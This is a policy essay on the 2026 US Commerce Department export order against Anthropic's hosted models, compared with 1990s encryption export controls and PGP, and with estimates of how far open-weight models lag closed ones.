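In his letter, Lutnick warned more broadly of an unacceptable risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use or obtain the models, according to Karen Freifeld of Reuters, who saw a copy. The letter did not specify which military intelligence uses he meant.

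Company staff and officials met repeatedly over the following two weeks. On June 26 Lutnick sent a second letter that let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to a list of approved organizations, but Fable 5 remained unavailable. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reports that the list had more than 100 American institutions, including government agencies. The approval also covered foreign employees of those organizations and of Anthropic. Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had committed to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases", as quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), but he did not define the phrase.

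On June 30, a third letter withdrew the license requirement for both models (Cybersecurity News, *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, 2026). Fable 5 was available worldwide again the next day (Bove, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, 2026). Anthropic had negotiated throughout and never challenged the order in court.

### Is using a hosted model an export?

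The published letter cites two provisions as the basis for the order. The first, 15 C.F.R. § 744.22, is part of the EAR and lets BIS require a license when an item might end up with military intelligence services in certain countries. The second, 50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1), is part of the Export Control Reform Act, the 2018 law that authorizes the EAR, and allows interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. Some accounts wrongly trace the order to 4E091, which the letter does not cite.

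Neither fits the order neatly. The first concerns a short list of countries, but Lutnick applied it to the whole world. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) accepts that the models' reported abilities gave some factual basis for concern about foreign intelligence services, but finds no precedent for extending that concern to every foreign person regardless of country or use.

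On June 18, two Democratic and two Republican members of the House wrote to Lutnick about the second provision. They asked whether the department had followed the interagency and public-notice process that another part of the same section requires (Rep. Liccardo's office, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). According to S&P Global (2026), BIS head Jeffrey Kessler told a House hearing in July that there had been no interagency review and that the law did not require one.

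Both provisions also apply only if something is exported, and Fable 5's users received only its answers. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, which were still on its website in June 2026, BIS treated access to cloud software as outside export controls if no technology or source code was transferred. It added in a 2016 rule that "theoretical or potential access" to technology does not count as a release.

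Congress seems to have read the law this way too. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS regulate remote use of controlled items. The bill is weak evidence about existing law, because it has not been enacted and legislators sometimes write into law a power that an agency already has. But together with three consistent BIS opinions, it puts the burden on the government to explain what had changed.

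One answer Commerce could give is that access leaks the model, because a foreign laboratory can use distillation to copy its abilities. Anthropic has complained of foreign companies doing this. Harvard Law Review counters by comparing distillation to reconstructing source code from object code, the compiled form of a program. A skilled engineer can sometimes do this with effort, yet the deemed-export rule excludes object code. It is hard to see why the possibility of distillation should make access to a model count as a release of the model.

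The other argument is that some of a model's answers could themselves be controlled technology. The Export Control Reform Act defines technology to include information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, and Rozenshtein suggests that some outputs could qualify, such as those that help someone attack computer systems. This argument avoids the dispute over release, because the user plainly receives the output. But it would justify controls only on particular kinds of answers, and Lutnick's letter covered the models as a whole. He named no controlled item that their answers would help anyone to develop or use.

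Export law fits weights much better, because a company can send them to a server in Singapore or hand them to a foreign employee. Rozenshtein calls them "the actual technology item itself". But a control on weights alone would have done little about the problem the government described in June. Anthropic's customers never had the weights, so it would have affected only foreign employees with access to them, possibly including some needed to repair the safeguards.

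According to Harvard Law Review, Anthropic could also argue that the exclusion for published material covers its models because so many people used them. This argument looks weak because Anthropic let people use the models without giving anyone a copy to pass on.

### The Legion lawsuit

Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada, had built its platform on Fable 5. On June 23 it sued the federal government in Washington, asking a judge to cancel the order and stop officials from enforcing it. According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026), Legion's main claim was that the order went beyond what the Export Control Reform Act allows. In particular, Legion argued that neither the act nor the EAR definition of an export supports treating cloud access as a release.

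It also argued that Fable's outputs are "informational materials", a term from the International Emergency Economic Powers Act. That act is the basis for most US economic sanctions, but the president cannot use it to restrict the flow of such materials. Lutnick instead cited the Export Control Reform Act, which has no equivalent limit, so this argument was probably weaker than the one about access.

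Legion dropped the case after Anthropic restored access, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, a notice from the company's own lawyers. The suit therefore ended without a ruling on whether using a hosted model is an export. The June 30 letter withdrew the license requirement but did not settle whether the legal theory behind it was valid, so BIS could send another "is informed" letter at any time.

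### Where open weights stand

The June order concerned hosted models, and it worked within hours because Anthropic still held every copy. It is therefore weak evidence about controls on published files, but it shows that the Commerce Department was willing to act quickly against an AI model, on a contested legal theory and without a public rule.

The published exclusion still protects open-weight developers, but it is slightly narrower than the everyday meaning of "open". The EAR count software as published only if recipients are free to pass it on. ComplexDiscovery's *Open Weights, Open Questions* notes that developers usually release open weights under a license, and a model whose license lets anyone run it but forbids redistribution might not qualify. The Diffusion Rule used the same definition, so it would have treated such a model as closed.

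Weights that a developer plans to release can be subject to the EAR until it posts them, so BIS might try to stop a first posting by sending an "is informed" letter the day before. Nothing that happened in June tested this, and a developer who received such a letter would have constitutional objections that a company hosting a model might not have.

From July 2026, the administration's proposals on open weights targeted Chinese models. Export law is poorly suited to restricting them, because a Beijing company that posts its own weights exports nothing from the United States. Even the Diffusion Rule's provision on models trained abroad applied only to closed weights. Executive Order 13873 fits better because it concerns foreign adversaries' technology coming into American networks. The Harvard Law Review found that order unsuitable as a basis for the action against Anthropic because it targets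 imports.

The administration has reportedly exempted American open-weight models from the pre-release review under Executive Order 14409. The review is voluntary, so the exemption changes little on paper. But HSF Kramer doubts that the review is voluntary in practice, because a developer that declines it risks an order like the one Anthropic received. The exemption would relieve open-weight developers of that pressure, even though their models cannot be withdrawn after release if they have a problem that a review would have found.

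In their letter, the four House members had asked Lutnick whether other public models, including open-weight ones, had the same capability that worried him in Anthropic's, and whether his department had tested them all against one standard. If a freely downloadable model could do the same things, shutting off Fable 5 would have protected very little.

As of December 2026, an American developer can still publish model weights without an export license, as it could before the Diffusion Rule. BIS wrote the regulations that allow this, as it did for public encryption code, and it can amend them.

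## How strong encryption became available abroad

Critics of the encryption controls argued that foreigners could get strong encryption without American help. Suppose an engineering firm in Milan wanted 128-bit encryption in 1996, but American companies could easily sell it only 40-bit encryption. If a German company sold 128-bit software that did the same job, the firm would buy that. An American company would lose the sale, and the NSA would be no better able to read the firm's messages. A control that one country maintains alone works only while buyers have no good substitute, so it weakens as foreign suppliers catch up.

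This argument depends on people looking elsewhere for strong encryption when they can't get it from an American company. Officials replied that most people would not bother and would keep using whatever came with their American software. Evidence from the 1990s partly supports both sides.

### Why encryption was easy to supply

Foreign programmers could use DES, which the US government had published, instead of inventing their own algorithms. Its 56-bit key looked short by the 1990s, but running a message through DES three times, a method called Triple DES, gave a total key length of 112 bits with two different keys or 168 bits with three. Swiss researchers had published IDEA, an algorithm with a 128-bit key, and the American cryptographer Bruce Schneier described another, Blowfish, in a programmers' magazine in 1994. RC2 and RC4 were proprietary, but both had appeared on the internet by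 1996.

Encryption programs can also be very short. RC4 takes about a dozen lines of C. It uses the key to shuffle a list of the numbers 0 to 255, then repeatedly swaps two entries, reads one out, and combines it with the next byte of the message. The same code works with a 40-bit or a 128-bit key, so the strong version is no harder to write than the weak one.

Encryption software needed no factory and ran on ordinary PCs. The National Research Council thought officials could control encryption hardware much as they controlled other munitions, but a disk with an encryption program on it looked like any other disk. Anyone who took one copy abroad could make any number of perfect copies. The hostile governments that most interested American intelligence were also the least likely to worry about pirating American software.

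Many countries had people who could design strong encryption. In 1997 the National Institute of Standards and Technology asked for algorithms to replace DES, the government's encryption standard. *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products* (Hoffman, Balenson et al., 1999) reports that entrants from eleven foreign countries submitted 10 of the 15 candidates. The institute eventually chose a Belgian design.

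American companies also helped create foreign suppliers. A company could legally sell a foreign partner a product's source code without encryption, and the partner could add encryption and sell the result. In September 1998 a subcommittee of the President's Export Council, which advised the government on encryption exports, found that such partnerships had built up skills in Germany, Switzerland, Canada, Russia and Israel. It called the partnerships legally risky for the American partners, but many companies thought the business was worth the risk.

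### The spread of PGP

Philip Zimmermann, a programmer in Colorado, wrote a free email encryption program called Pretty Good Privacy (PGP). It used public-key cryptography, a method from the late 1970s that lets two people who have never met exchange secret messages without first sending a key by courier. In 1991 a Senate bill included a nonbinding resolution that makers of communications equipment should let the government read encrypted messages. Zimmermann released PGP so that Americans would have strong encryption before a law could ban it, according to his statement for Daniel Bernstein's lawsuit, *Declaration of Philip R. Zimmermann*.

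Zimmermann (2001) recalls in *PGP Marks 10th Anniversary* that he sent PGP to two friends on June 5, 1991. One posted it to Peacenet, an internet service that political activists around the world could use. The other posted it to Usenet, a worldwide network of discussion groups, and marked it "US only" at Zimmermann's request. Zimmermann believed the tag would keep the posting inside the country, but it was only advisory and had little effect on where the message went.

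Volunteers from around the world offered to help improve the program, and in September 1992 they and Zimmermann released PGP 2.0, which ran on several kinds of computer and came in about ten languages. Customs agents called him the following February, and prosecutors took the case to a grand jury in San Jose, according to the Internet Hall of Fame. The prosecutors suspected him of breaking the munitions rules when PGP left the country. In November 1994 Customs officers detained him at an airport near Washington and questioned him without his lawyer.

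The US attorney dropped the case in January 1996 without giving a reason. Zimmermann would have faced 51 months in prison if convicted, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Computer Software Writer Won't Be Prosecuted*. Because the case never reached trial, it did not settle whether putting a program on the internet counted as exporting it. Under rules that Clinton ordered in November 1996, later postings of encryption did count as exports.

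Zimmermann maintained during the investigation that other people had put PGP online. In *PGP Marks 30th Anniversary* (2021), he admits that he had wanted it to spread all over the world but could not say so at the time because prosecutors would have used the admission to prove intent. He adds that the investigation made PGP more popular. He also reports that Robert Morris Sr., who had retired from the NSA, told him in 2004 that the agency had feared PGP's source code would teach many people how to write such software. This is a secondhand recollection, but it fits the government's practice of controlling source code more tightly than object code.

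PGP's supporters also found a legal way to export it. In 1995 MIT Press published the source code as a $55 book, in a typeface that a scanner could read, so anyone could turn the pages back into a working program. The publisher had asked the State Department to confirm that the book was free of export controls, but the department still had not answered when Zimmermann wrote his declaration the following year.

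Activists used this route on a larger scale in 1997. Zimmermann's company printed the source code of PGP 5.0 in 12 volumes totaling 6,000 pages, and a group of activists took the books to Norway to scan, according to The Irish Times' *Publish and be scanned*. Scanners misread characters, and a single wrong one can stop a program from compiling, so the printed pages carried error-correcting codes that could help a volunteer's computer find mistakes. In *New PGP signatures*, a message to an internet mailing list, Green (1997) asked for proofreaders outside the United States to take 100 pages each. *Text Formatting in Literary Works*, a pseudonymous post from that August (Antonomasia, 1997), reports that about 80 people did the proofreading and that the program had compiled.

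The Commerce Department had reserved the right to control printed code that a scanner could read, but the books left the country legally. Working around the rule on electronic files took a determined group of volunteers about two months. Earlier versions of PGP had been circulating abroad for six years, so the scanning mainly gave people outside the United States a new version they could use without relying on an illegal export.

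### Counting foreign products

PGP was one strong encryption program that had spread abroad. Opponents of the controls cited a list kept by Trusted Information Systems (TIS), an American computer-security company, to show that foreigners had many to choose from. TIS began the list in April 1993, and by December 1997 it included 656 foreign products from 29 countries and 963 American ones.

The government did its own study in 1995. Commerce Department staff asked 31 US embassies about local demand and the American share of the market. The NSA acquired 28 foreign products, made by 22 companies in 10 countries, and its codebreakers examined them. Banisar circulated the declassified summary in *Commerce Report on Crypto Availability* (1996) for the Electronic Privacy Information Center, which was suing for the full text. Of the 28 products, 21 claimed to use DES and the rest used their makers'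 own algorithms. Foreign sellers had sometimes supplied DES for uses other than banking, the main use for which American companies could export it.

The NSA had blacked out its findings on the quality of the products in the public summary. In its press release, the Commerce Department said only that some were less secure than advertised. The summary did show that foreign companies competed in software whose main purpose was security, and that British, German and Israeli firms were strong rivals in several markets. All the general-purpose programs with encryption that the department found, such as word processors and databases, were American.

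Sources in 14 of the 31 countries reported that US controls limited American market share, while sources in seven saw little or no effect. The department also sent a questionnaire to 206 software vendors and other interested parties. Only 36 makers of encryption software completed it, and most could not or would not put a figure on their losses. William Reinsch, the under secretary of commerce responsible for export controls, told the Senate that the response was disappointing. He testified in *New Directions in Commercial Encryption Policy* (1996) that the controls had so far done little harm to makers of general-purpose software, but he accepted that foreign firms would eventually "step in to fill the void" if American companies could not meet demand for strong encryption.

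Three years later, Hoffman and colleagues updated the TIS list. They posted requests for information to mailing lists, read buyers' guides and trade magazines, and searched the web. By May 1999 they had found 805 foreign products from 35 countries, 149 more than in 1997. Britain had the most, with 139, followed by Germany with 104. Others came from Russia, India and Iran. At least 167 products, about a fifth of the total, used an algorithm stronger than DES, most often Triple DES. Hoffman's team also counted 512 foreign companies, in at least 67 countries, that made or distributed encryption products.

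Americans for Computer Privacy, which campaigned against the controls, paid for part of this survey, and two of its five authors worked for Network Associates, an American security software company. They listed the products' countries and algorithms, so readers could check many of the claims. The growth figure is less reliable. They found the additional products in three weeks, mostly by searching the web, and TIS may have missed some that already existed in 1997. Even so, a foreign buyer in 1999 clearly had many strong products to choose from.

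### What the counts left out

The surveys could not show whether the products were any good. In 1996 TIS had brochures for more than 800 products worldwide but had obtained fewer than a tenth of the products themselves. The National Research Council read brochures and manuals for several foreign products and found serious weaknesses. One British product accepted a one-character key. An Israeli product came with a vendor-supplied "super-password". A Danish product used DES but had users type the key as eight characters. A user who typed only lowercase letters would be choosing from 26⁸ keys, or about 2.1 × 10¹¹. That is fewer than a 40-bit key allows, and a machine as fast as EFF's DES Cracker could try them all in under three seconds.

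American products were not necessarily better than foreign ones. The council cited a magazine reviewer, unskilled in cryptography, who took less than two hours to open protected files from four of eight popular American programs. Hoffman and colleagues judged foreign and American products comparable in average quality, based on those that TIS and its successor had obtained, but they published no test results.

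A stronger objection to the surveys was that people mostly use the encryption built into software they already have. The council found that very few foreign companies offered this, while American companies made more than half of the world's information technology sales. Limits on American exports therefore affected what most people used. Netscape let anyone download its 40-bit browser but sold the stronger version only as boxed software, so the weaker one was much more common even in the United States. Microsoft shipped Windows NT 4 worldwide with a 40-bit encryption module. American customers could replace it with a stronger one, but the council expected many would not.

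The government's defense of the controls relied on this difference between having access to strong encryption and using it. According to the Congressional Research Service, supporters conceded that strong products without key recovery existed, but said few people used them. Supporters hoped to slow the spread of these products until a new generation with key recovery replaced them. Meanwhile, intelligence agencies could keep reading a large share of foreign messages because the senders had not encrypted them.

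The council agreed that the controls had slowed the use of encryption abroad, but did not consider them the only cause. Few Americans used encryption either, although they could legally buy any strength, so much of the low use abroad may have come from a lack of interest in security. The comparison is imperfect because the export rules had also weakened the software that Americans used. The controls worked best against people who made little effort to keep secrets. The council noted that major powers had their own practically unbreakable encryption, which American export rules could not take away.

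Some foreign companies strengthened the encryption in American software. Brokat, a German company founded in 1994, sold online-banking software that could add 128-bit encryption to an ordinary 40-bit browser. Its Irish-British rival Baltimore Technologies routed a browser's traffic through Java programs that encrypted it with 128-bit RC4. A bank's customers could thus get strong encryption without choosing it themselves. By 1998 Brokat had half of the European internet-banking market, according to the Export Council's subcommittee, and its customers included Deutsche Bank. The subcommittee warned that the number of foreign products was a poor measure of the controls' effect, and considered Brokat's success in a whole line of business a more serious danger.

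The administration's public position changed late. In early 1999, the Bureau of Export Administration cited the 1995 study in *Encryption (Section 742.15)* to tell Congress that claims of widespread foreign availability were inaccurate. It also reported TIS's much newer count of 656 foreign products, but maintained that American encryption was better on the whole. The Bureau's *2000 Foreign Policy Report* acknowledged the growing use of encryption overseas and described the new export policy as a response to international market developments. Agencies often give such reasons for decisions made on other grounds, so this does not establish that foreign competition was decisive.

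### The 1998 Wassenaar agreement

The administration also tried to persuade other governments to limit their encryption exports. If German and British companies faced the same rules as American ones, customers who were refused American products would have fewer other suppliers. It worked through the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 33 countries, including the United States, that coordinated export controls on weapons and on technology with military uses. Each member issued its own licenses under its own laws.

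Wassenaar's control list already included encryption, but a general exemption let members export mass-market software with keys of any length. At a meeting in Vienna on December 2 and 3, 1998, the members ended that exemption for encryption and agreed on new thresholds:

- Products with symmetric keys of 56 bits or less, where the same key encrypts and decrypts, no longer needed control.
- Mass-market products, in software or hardware, were exempt up to 64 bits. This limit would lapse after two years unless the members renewed it.
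- Software in the public domain stayed exempt at any key length.

In a press statement reproduced in USIS Washington File's *U.S. Praises Encryption Controls Decision* (1998), the US Commerce Department welcomed the agreement for closing "a significant loophole", and its negotiator, David Aaron, said it went a long way toward leveling the playing field for exporters. In IAB's *1998 Statements on Cryptography* (1998), the bodies that oversee internet technical standards deplored the agreement's further limits on encryption software.

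The German economics ministry described the same agreement as a relaxation of controls. It said in a press release that there would still be no ban on exporting encryption and that "certain states" had failed to win special treatment for products with key recovery. The lawyer Christopher Kuner, who translated the release, identifies those states as the United States (Kuner 1998, *German Government Declares Victory over US at Wassenaar*).

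Both descriptions were partly right, because Wassenaar specified what its members should control but not when they should refuse a license. The agreement gave governments legal authority to review sales of strong mass-market software, but they could still approve every sale. That September, the subcommittee had found that German companies sometimes waited two or three months for a license to export a new product but knew they would get it. American companies could not be sure of getting a license, so they hesitated to promise delivery to foreign customers.

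Another gap was the exemption for public-domain software, which covered any software that people could pass on without restriction, even if it was under copyright. EFA, an Australian digital-rights group, concluded in *Wassenaar Arrangement 1998* that this seemed to leave at least the free version of PGP outside the controls. The members had also not made clear whether the rules applied to software on a website or in an email, according to early national readings collected in Taylor's *preliminary Wassenaar details from three countries* (1998).

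Several countries with encryption industries did not belong to Wassenaar. One was Israel, home of Check Point, which had 23 percent of the world market for firewalls (programs that screen network traffic) and sold Triple DES with 168-bit keys. The United States began allowing companies to export products with keys of any length in January 2000, before the two-year limit on mass-market products had run out.

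## Whether open-weight models are already beyond the reach of US controls

As of December 2026, the strongest open-weight AI model is Chinese and free to download. A foreign firm that wants to run a capable model on its own servers can therefore find one outside the United States more easily than it could have found strong encryption in 1996.

The Beijing company Moonshot AI published the weights of that model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, on November 4, less than four months after launching its predecessor, Kimi K3. Zhipu, which calls itself Z.ai outside China, followed GLM 5.2 with GLM-5.3 in the late summer. According to The Next Web, the Paris company Mistral released the weights of its trillion-parameter model, Large 4, in late October. The strongest American open-weight model is Ergo, which Amazon released on December 1.

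A US ban on publishing weights would bind US companies such as Amazon but not foreign ones such as Moonshot, Zhipu or Mistral, and it could not recall copies people already have. An article in Just Security, an online journal of national-security law, concludes that shutting down American open-weight development "likely could not slow Chinese progress" and would instead steer the world toward Chinese models. Most governments, universities and startups can't afford to train a frontier model, so they will build on whichever open models exist.

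*Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) applies similar reasoning to hacking. Two weeks after the Commerce Department's order against Anthropic, the cybersecurity agencies of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand warned that AI was making attacks faster and more sophisticated. Uren takes this to mean that the agencies no longer think anyone can keep such abilities from malicious users. He agrees, because open-weight models have closed the gap with the frontier.

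Whether the gap has closed is something researchers can measure, and most of them still find one of several months.

### How far behind open-weight models are

Researchers usually express the gap as a lag, the time between a closed model reaching some score and an open-weight model matching it. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, used an index from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis that puts models from different years on one scale. For each open-weight release, he measured the time from the first day a publicly available closed model had scored at least as high to the day the weights became public.

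Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level on September 1, 64 days before Moonshot published the weights. By December 3 nobody had published a better open-weight model, so the lag had grown to 93 days. Ergo scored 323, a level that Fable 5 had reached 177 days earlier. The best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. The lags for earlier releases were similar, at 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, 130 for DeepSeek-R1 and 95 for Kimi K3.

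In cybersecurity the lag is longer. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, compared models on an index that the research group Epoch AI built from cybersecurity tests. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in the group's newsletter *The Epoch Brief*, report a score of 160 for GLM-5.3, then the best open-weight model. That put it between OpenAI's GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162), while the best closed models had reached 171. Some of the scores are based on only a few tests.

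Raschka's estimate of three months and Epoch AI's of six or seven are compatible, since a model can be close to the frontier in general and further behind at hacking. The two comparisons also used different open-weight models, and Epoch AI published its figure in October, before the Kimi K3.1 Pro weights were out. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has since tested that model on three simulated computer networks. According to AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), it did about as well as a model that Anthropic had launched in June, five months before Moonshot published the weights. In July, AISI had estimated the lag in cyber capabilities at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025 (*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*).

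The figures also differ because some tests are public and others are private. *How far behind are open models?* found a lag of four to six months on nine public benchmarks and eight to ten months on eight private ones. Developers can prepare for a public test, or its questions can leak into their training data, so the private tests are probably a better guide to how a model handles new work. Epoch AI found a similar pattern when it gave six models 11 tasks from its staff's work. The closed models did best on well-defined jobs such as coding and data analysis, and the open-weight models struggled even with those.

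The measured lag also depends on which closed models are counted. Raschka counted only publicly available ones, while Epoch AI also included Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had given only to selected organizations. Including restricted models can lengthen the lag, though it made little difference here because GPT-5.5 passed GLM-5.3's score in the same month. No outside comparison can include the models that laboratories keep to themselves, so the true lag behind the best existing model is longer than any of these figures.

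A lag in months also implies a difference in ability. Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026), which favors open models, measures the length of the tasks a model can complete by how long they would take a person. For closed models that length doubles about every 5.5 months, and open-weight models trail by about 4.4 months. Closed models can therefore handle tasks about 2^(4.4/5.5), or 1.74, times as long as open-weight models can.

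In June 2026, *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (Dborin, 2026) extended the trend in open-weight models' lag on Artificial Analysis's main index and found that the lag would reach zero on that date. Dborin doubted the result because the average lag across 18 separate benchmarks had stayed just under five months throughout. On 3 December, Raschka measured a lag of 93 days on a related index.

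### The delay a ban would buy

A US ban on publishing weights delays public access to an ability only until someone outside its reach publishes an equal model. Suppose a closed model reaches some level of ability. Let *A* be the number of months until an American developer would publish open weights at that level, and *F* the number of months until a foreign developer would. Then

delay = max(0, *F* − *A*)

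*F* is about three and *A* is about six on Raschka's figures for general ability. *F* minus *A* is negative, so the delay is zero. Blocking Ergo would not have kept anyone from getting a model of that general ability, because anyone could already download Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored higher and had been out for 27 days when Amazon released Ergo.

The result changes if an American laboratory wants to publish its best model. If Anthropic had tried to release the weights of Fable 5.1 on September 1, a ban would have delayed public access to an open-weight model that good by 64 days, until November 4. In cybersecurity, where foreign open-weight models are further behind, the delay would have been around five to seven months. This case is hypothetical so far, because the American laboratories at the frontier host their best models instead of publishing the weights.

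It would also change if China stopped its companies from publishing weights. Everything up to Kimi K3.1 Pro would stay in circulation, so a US ban would still accomplish nothing against models at or below that level. For more capable models, the delay would depend on the next foreign supplier, and Mistral is an obvious candidate. The last two rows of the table assume, for illustration, that this supplier is a year behind the frontier.

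| Case | *A* (months) | *F* (months) | Delay (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General ability, December 2026 | 6 | 3 | 0 |
| A US laboratory publishes its best model at launch | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| The same, for cybersecurity | 0 | 5–7 | 5–7 |
| China halts releases | 6 | 12 | 6 |
| China halts releases and a US laboratory publishes at launch | 0 | 12 | 12 |

A permanent ban that delays each model by three months would keep the public three months behind where it would otherwise be, because the delay does not accumulate from one model to the next. Whether that delay is worthwhile depends on how much harm people could do with the newest models and how well defenders use the time.

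The calculation also shows why foreign availability did more damage to the encryption controls than it does to controls on AI models. Nobody could break a properly built foreign product with Triple DES by trying keys, and a better American cipher the following year would not have made it weaker. Once such products were on sale, the controls could no longer keep a determined buyer from strong encryption. AI models keep improving, so a foreign model that matches last summer's best models doesn't match this winter's. Each new closed model can do things that no model with published weights can do yet, which again raises the question of how long controls could delay others from getting those abilities.

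*F* and *A* are not fully independent, however. Foreign developers learn from American models, so an American release can shorten the foreign lag on later models. The formula also treats models with equal scores as interchangeable, but a single index can hide an ability in which the American model is well ahead.

### Chips and money as points of control

A few volunteers could write or copy an encryption program, but they could not train a frontier model. A training run at the AI Diffusion Rule's threshold of 10²⁶ operations would take about 28 million chip-hours on chips that each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second. At an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour, the run would cost about $56 million, not including staff, data, failed experiments or the chips' idle time. Only a few companies have the money, hardware and expertise for such a run, and a government can find all of them.

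Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still reduce the risks of open weights, but only at the right chokepoints. Chips are an obvious candidate because they are physical goods, and Sherman (2026) observes in *Why AI models like Claude Fable and Mythos defy traditional export control* that export controls on software and data have historically fared far worse than those on physical goods. The encryption controls could restrict little besides software, whereas with AI a government can try to restrict the hardware years before there are weights to post.

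The United States already restricts chip exports, but Chinese companies have gotten around the controls by using smuggled chips and renting American ones in overseas data centers. In November 2026 BIS issued a rule to stop the renting, which also added license requirements for five countries where the risk of diversion is high. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published in December, compares the computing power installed in the United States with what Chinese companies can use. It estimates that the US advantage in 2027 would be 12 to 1 instead of 6 to 1 if Washington enforces its controls strictly. Under a looser policy that let Chinese companies rent from American cloud providers, the advantage would peak at 7 to 1 that year.

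The US advantage in 2030 would depend heavily on how fast Chinese chip production grows. If it grows slowly, the advantage would be 17 to 1 under strict enforcement and 5 to 1 under the looser policy. If it grows quickly, those figures would fall to 5 to 1 and 3 to 1, so strict controls would still make a difference, but a much smaller one.

A large advantage in chips hasn't produced an equally large lead in models. Since 2022 about 72 percent of the world's AI computing power has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. They also report that the new capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year. If both countries' totals grew at that rate, China would now have about as much computing power as the United States had two years ago. Yet Moonshot was only two months behind on Raschka's measure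 when it published Kimi K3.1 Pro.

One explanation is that a developer needs enough chips for its own training runs, and a national total is a poor measure of whether it has them. A developer can also run fewer experiments by following methods that others have already shown to work. Tighter chip controls might therefore lengthen the lag by much less than the ratios suggest. The November rule came too late to affect any of the models now in circulation, so its effect cannot be judged from them.

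Chips also limit what people can do with a model after its release. PGP ran on home computers, while the most capable open-weight models can need hardware worth millions of dollars to run at full capacity. A government could in principle restrict access to that hardware, but small users can rent it for the time they need. In an Epoch AI test, GLM-5.3 broke into six versions of the Firefox browser at a cost of about $1,000 each.

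### Copying through distillation

American laboratories can also decide who may use their hosted models, which affects how quickly others can catch up through distillation, or training on a stronger model's answers. A company that wants its model to write better code could collect a few hundred thousand programming problems, have the stronger model solve each one, run the solutions, discard those that fail, and train on the rest. The company would still need chips and a reasonably capable model of its own, but it would skip much of the work of producing good examples.

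Tech Policy Press reports that some administration officials suggested they would restrict Chinese open-weight models in retaliation for alleged distillation of American ones. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent warned that "open source is not open season on American IP", as quoted in Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026), which defends open weights. These complaints do not establish how much of the Chinese models' ability came from copying. One would expect a lag of a few months both from developers who have to wait for a stronger model before they can copy it and from developers who do their own research with fewer chips.

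The delay calculation depends partly on how much Chinese developers rely on distillation. If they rely on it heavily, American companies could increase *F* by checking who their customers are and blocking bulk collection of answers. These measures would not affect models already published, but they would make a ban on American open weights more effective against later models. If Chinese developers rely on distillation only a little, stricter access would mainly inconvenience ordinary customers.

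Publishing a frontier model's weights would give up this control. A foreign developer could then collect as many answers as its hardware allowed, with no company watching for suspicious use. It could also skip distillation and fine-tune the American model directly. This is the best reason to think a ban could have some effect even when a foreign model is close behind. But it applies only when the American model is ahead, and Ergo was not ahead of Kimi K3.1 Pro.

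### Whether China will keep publishing

The availability argument depends on Chinese companies continuing to release their best models, which they can do only if their government tolerates it. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, has no doubt that the Chinese government could stop the releases, by law or other means, but concludes that it has not yet decided how to balance openness against control.

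President Xi Jinping's speech at an AI conference in Shanghai in July 2026 is weak evidence of what Beijing will do about a more dangerous model. Xi said countries should encourage "open source and openness", which some observers took as a commitment to open weights. Webster points out that Xi next spoke about awareness of risk and keeping AI secure and controllable, and that the phrase about openness dates from a 2017 government plan, written before today's language models existed.

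China has several reasons to let the releases continue. Open models have spread Chinese technology around the world and helped startups attract investment and staff. They may also bring customers to Chinese cloud providers. *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) compares this to Huawei's approach in telecommunications, with China giving away the weights and selling related products to users who come to depend on them. The chip shortage is another reason, because a company that can't serve users worldwide can let them run the model on their own hardware. American chip controls may encourage Chinese companies to publish their models, even while making the next ones harder to train.

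Webster thinks Beijing is more likely to act in response to a cyber threat to Chinese interests than because dissidents can use open models to organize, as people often speculate. He doubts that organizing by dissidents would prompt action, because China already verifies the identity of internet users and monitors the platforms dissidents would need to reach a large audience.

Chinese companies have begun to show some caution of their own. In August 2026 Zhipu delayed the release of GLM-5.3's weights, citing safety. A researcher at Concordia AI, a Beijing safety consultancy, said that to the best of their knowledge no Chinese laboratory had publicly done this before (*China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence*, 2026). But the delay was short, and by September 17 a US government testing center was assessing GLM-5.3 as an open-weight model, according to *GLM-5.3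 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), published by Anthropic. Fasano and colleagues judged that the model had strong abilities of the same kind as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced about five months earlier and withheld from the general public.

Even a short wait before release increases *F*. If every Chinese laboratory held back its weights for an extra two months, the lag in general ability would rise from about three months to five, still less than the six months for American open-weight models. A US ban would begin to delay access to general ability only if Chinese laboratories waited more than about three extra months, or if American developers published sooner.

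When Webster wrote in August, American and British government testers had rated the best Chinese models well behind the frontier in offensive hacking. Moonshot published the Kimi K3.1 Pro weights less than three months later. If Beijing would intervene over a model's hacking ability, a model comparable to Mythos 5 was apparently not capable enough to make it do so.

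## Commercial pressure over encryption and over open weights

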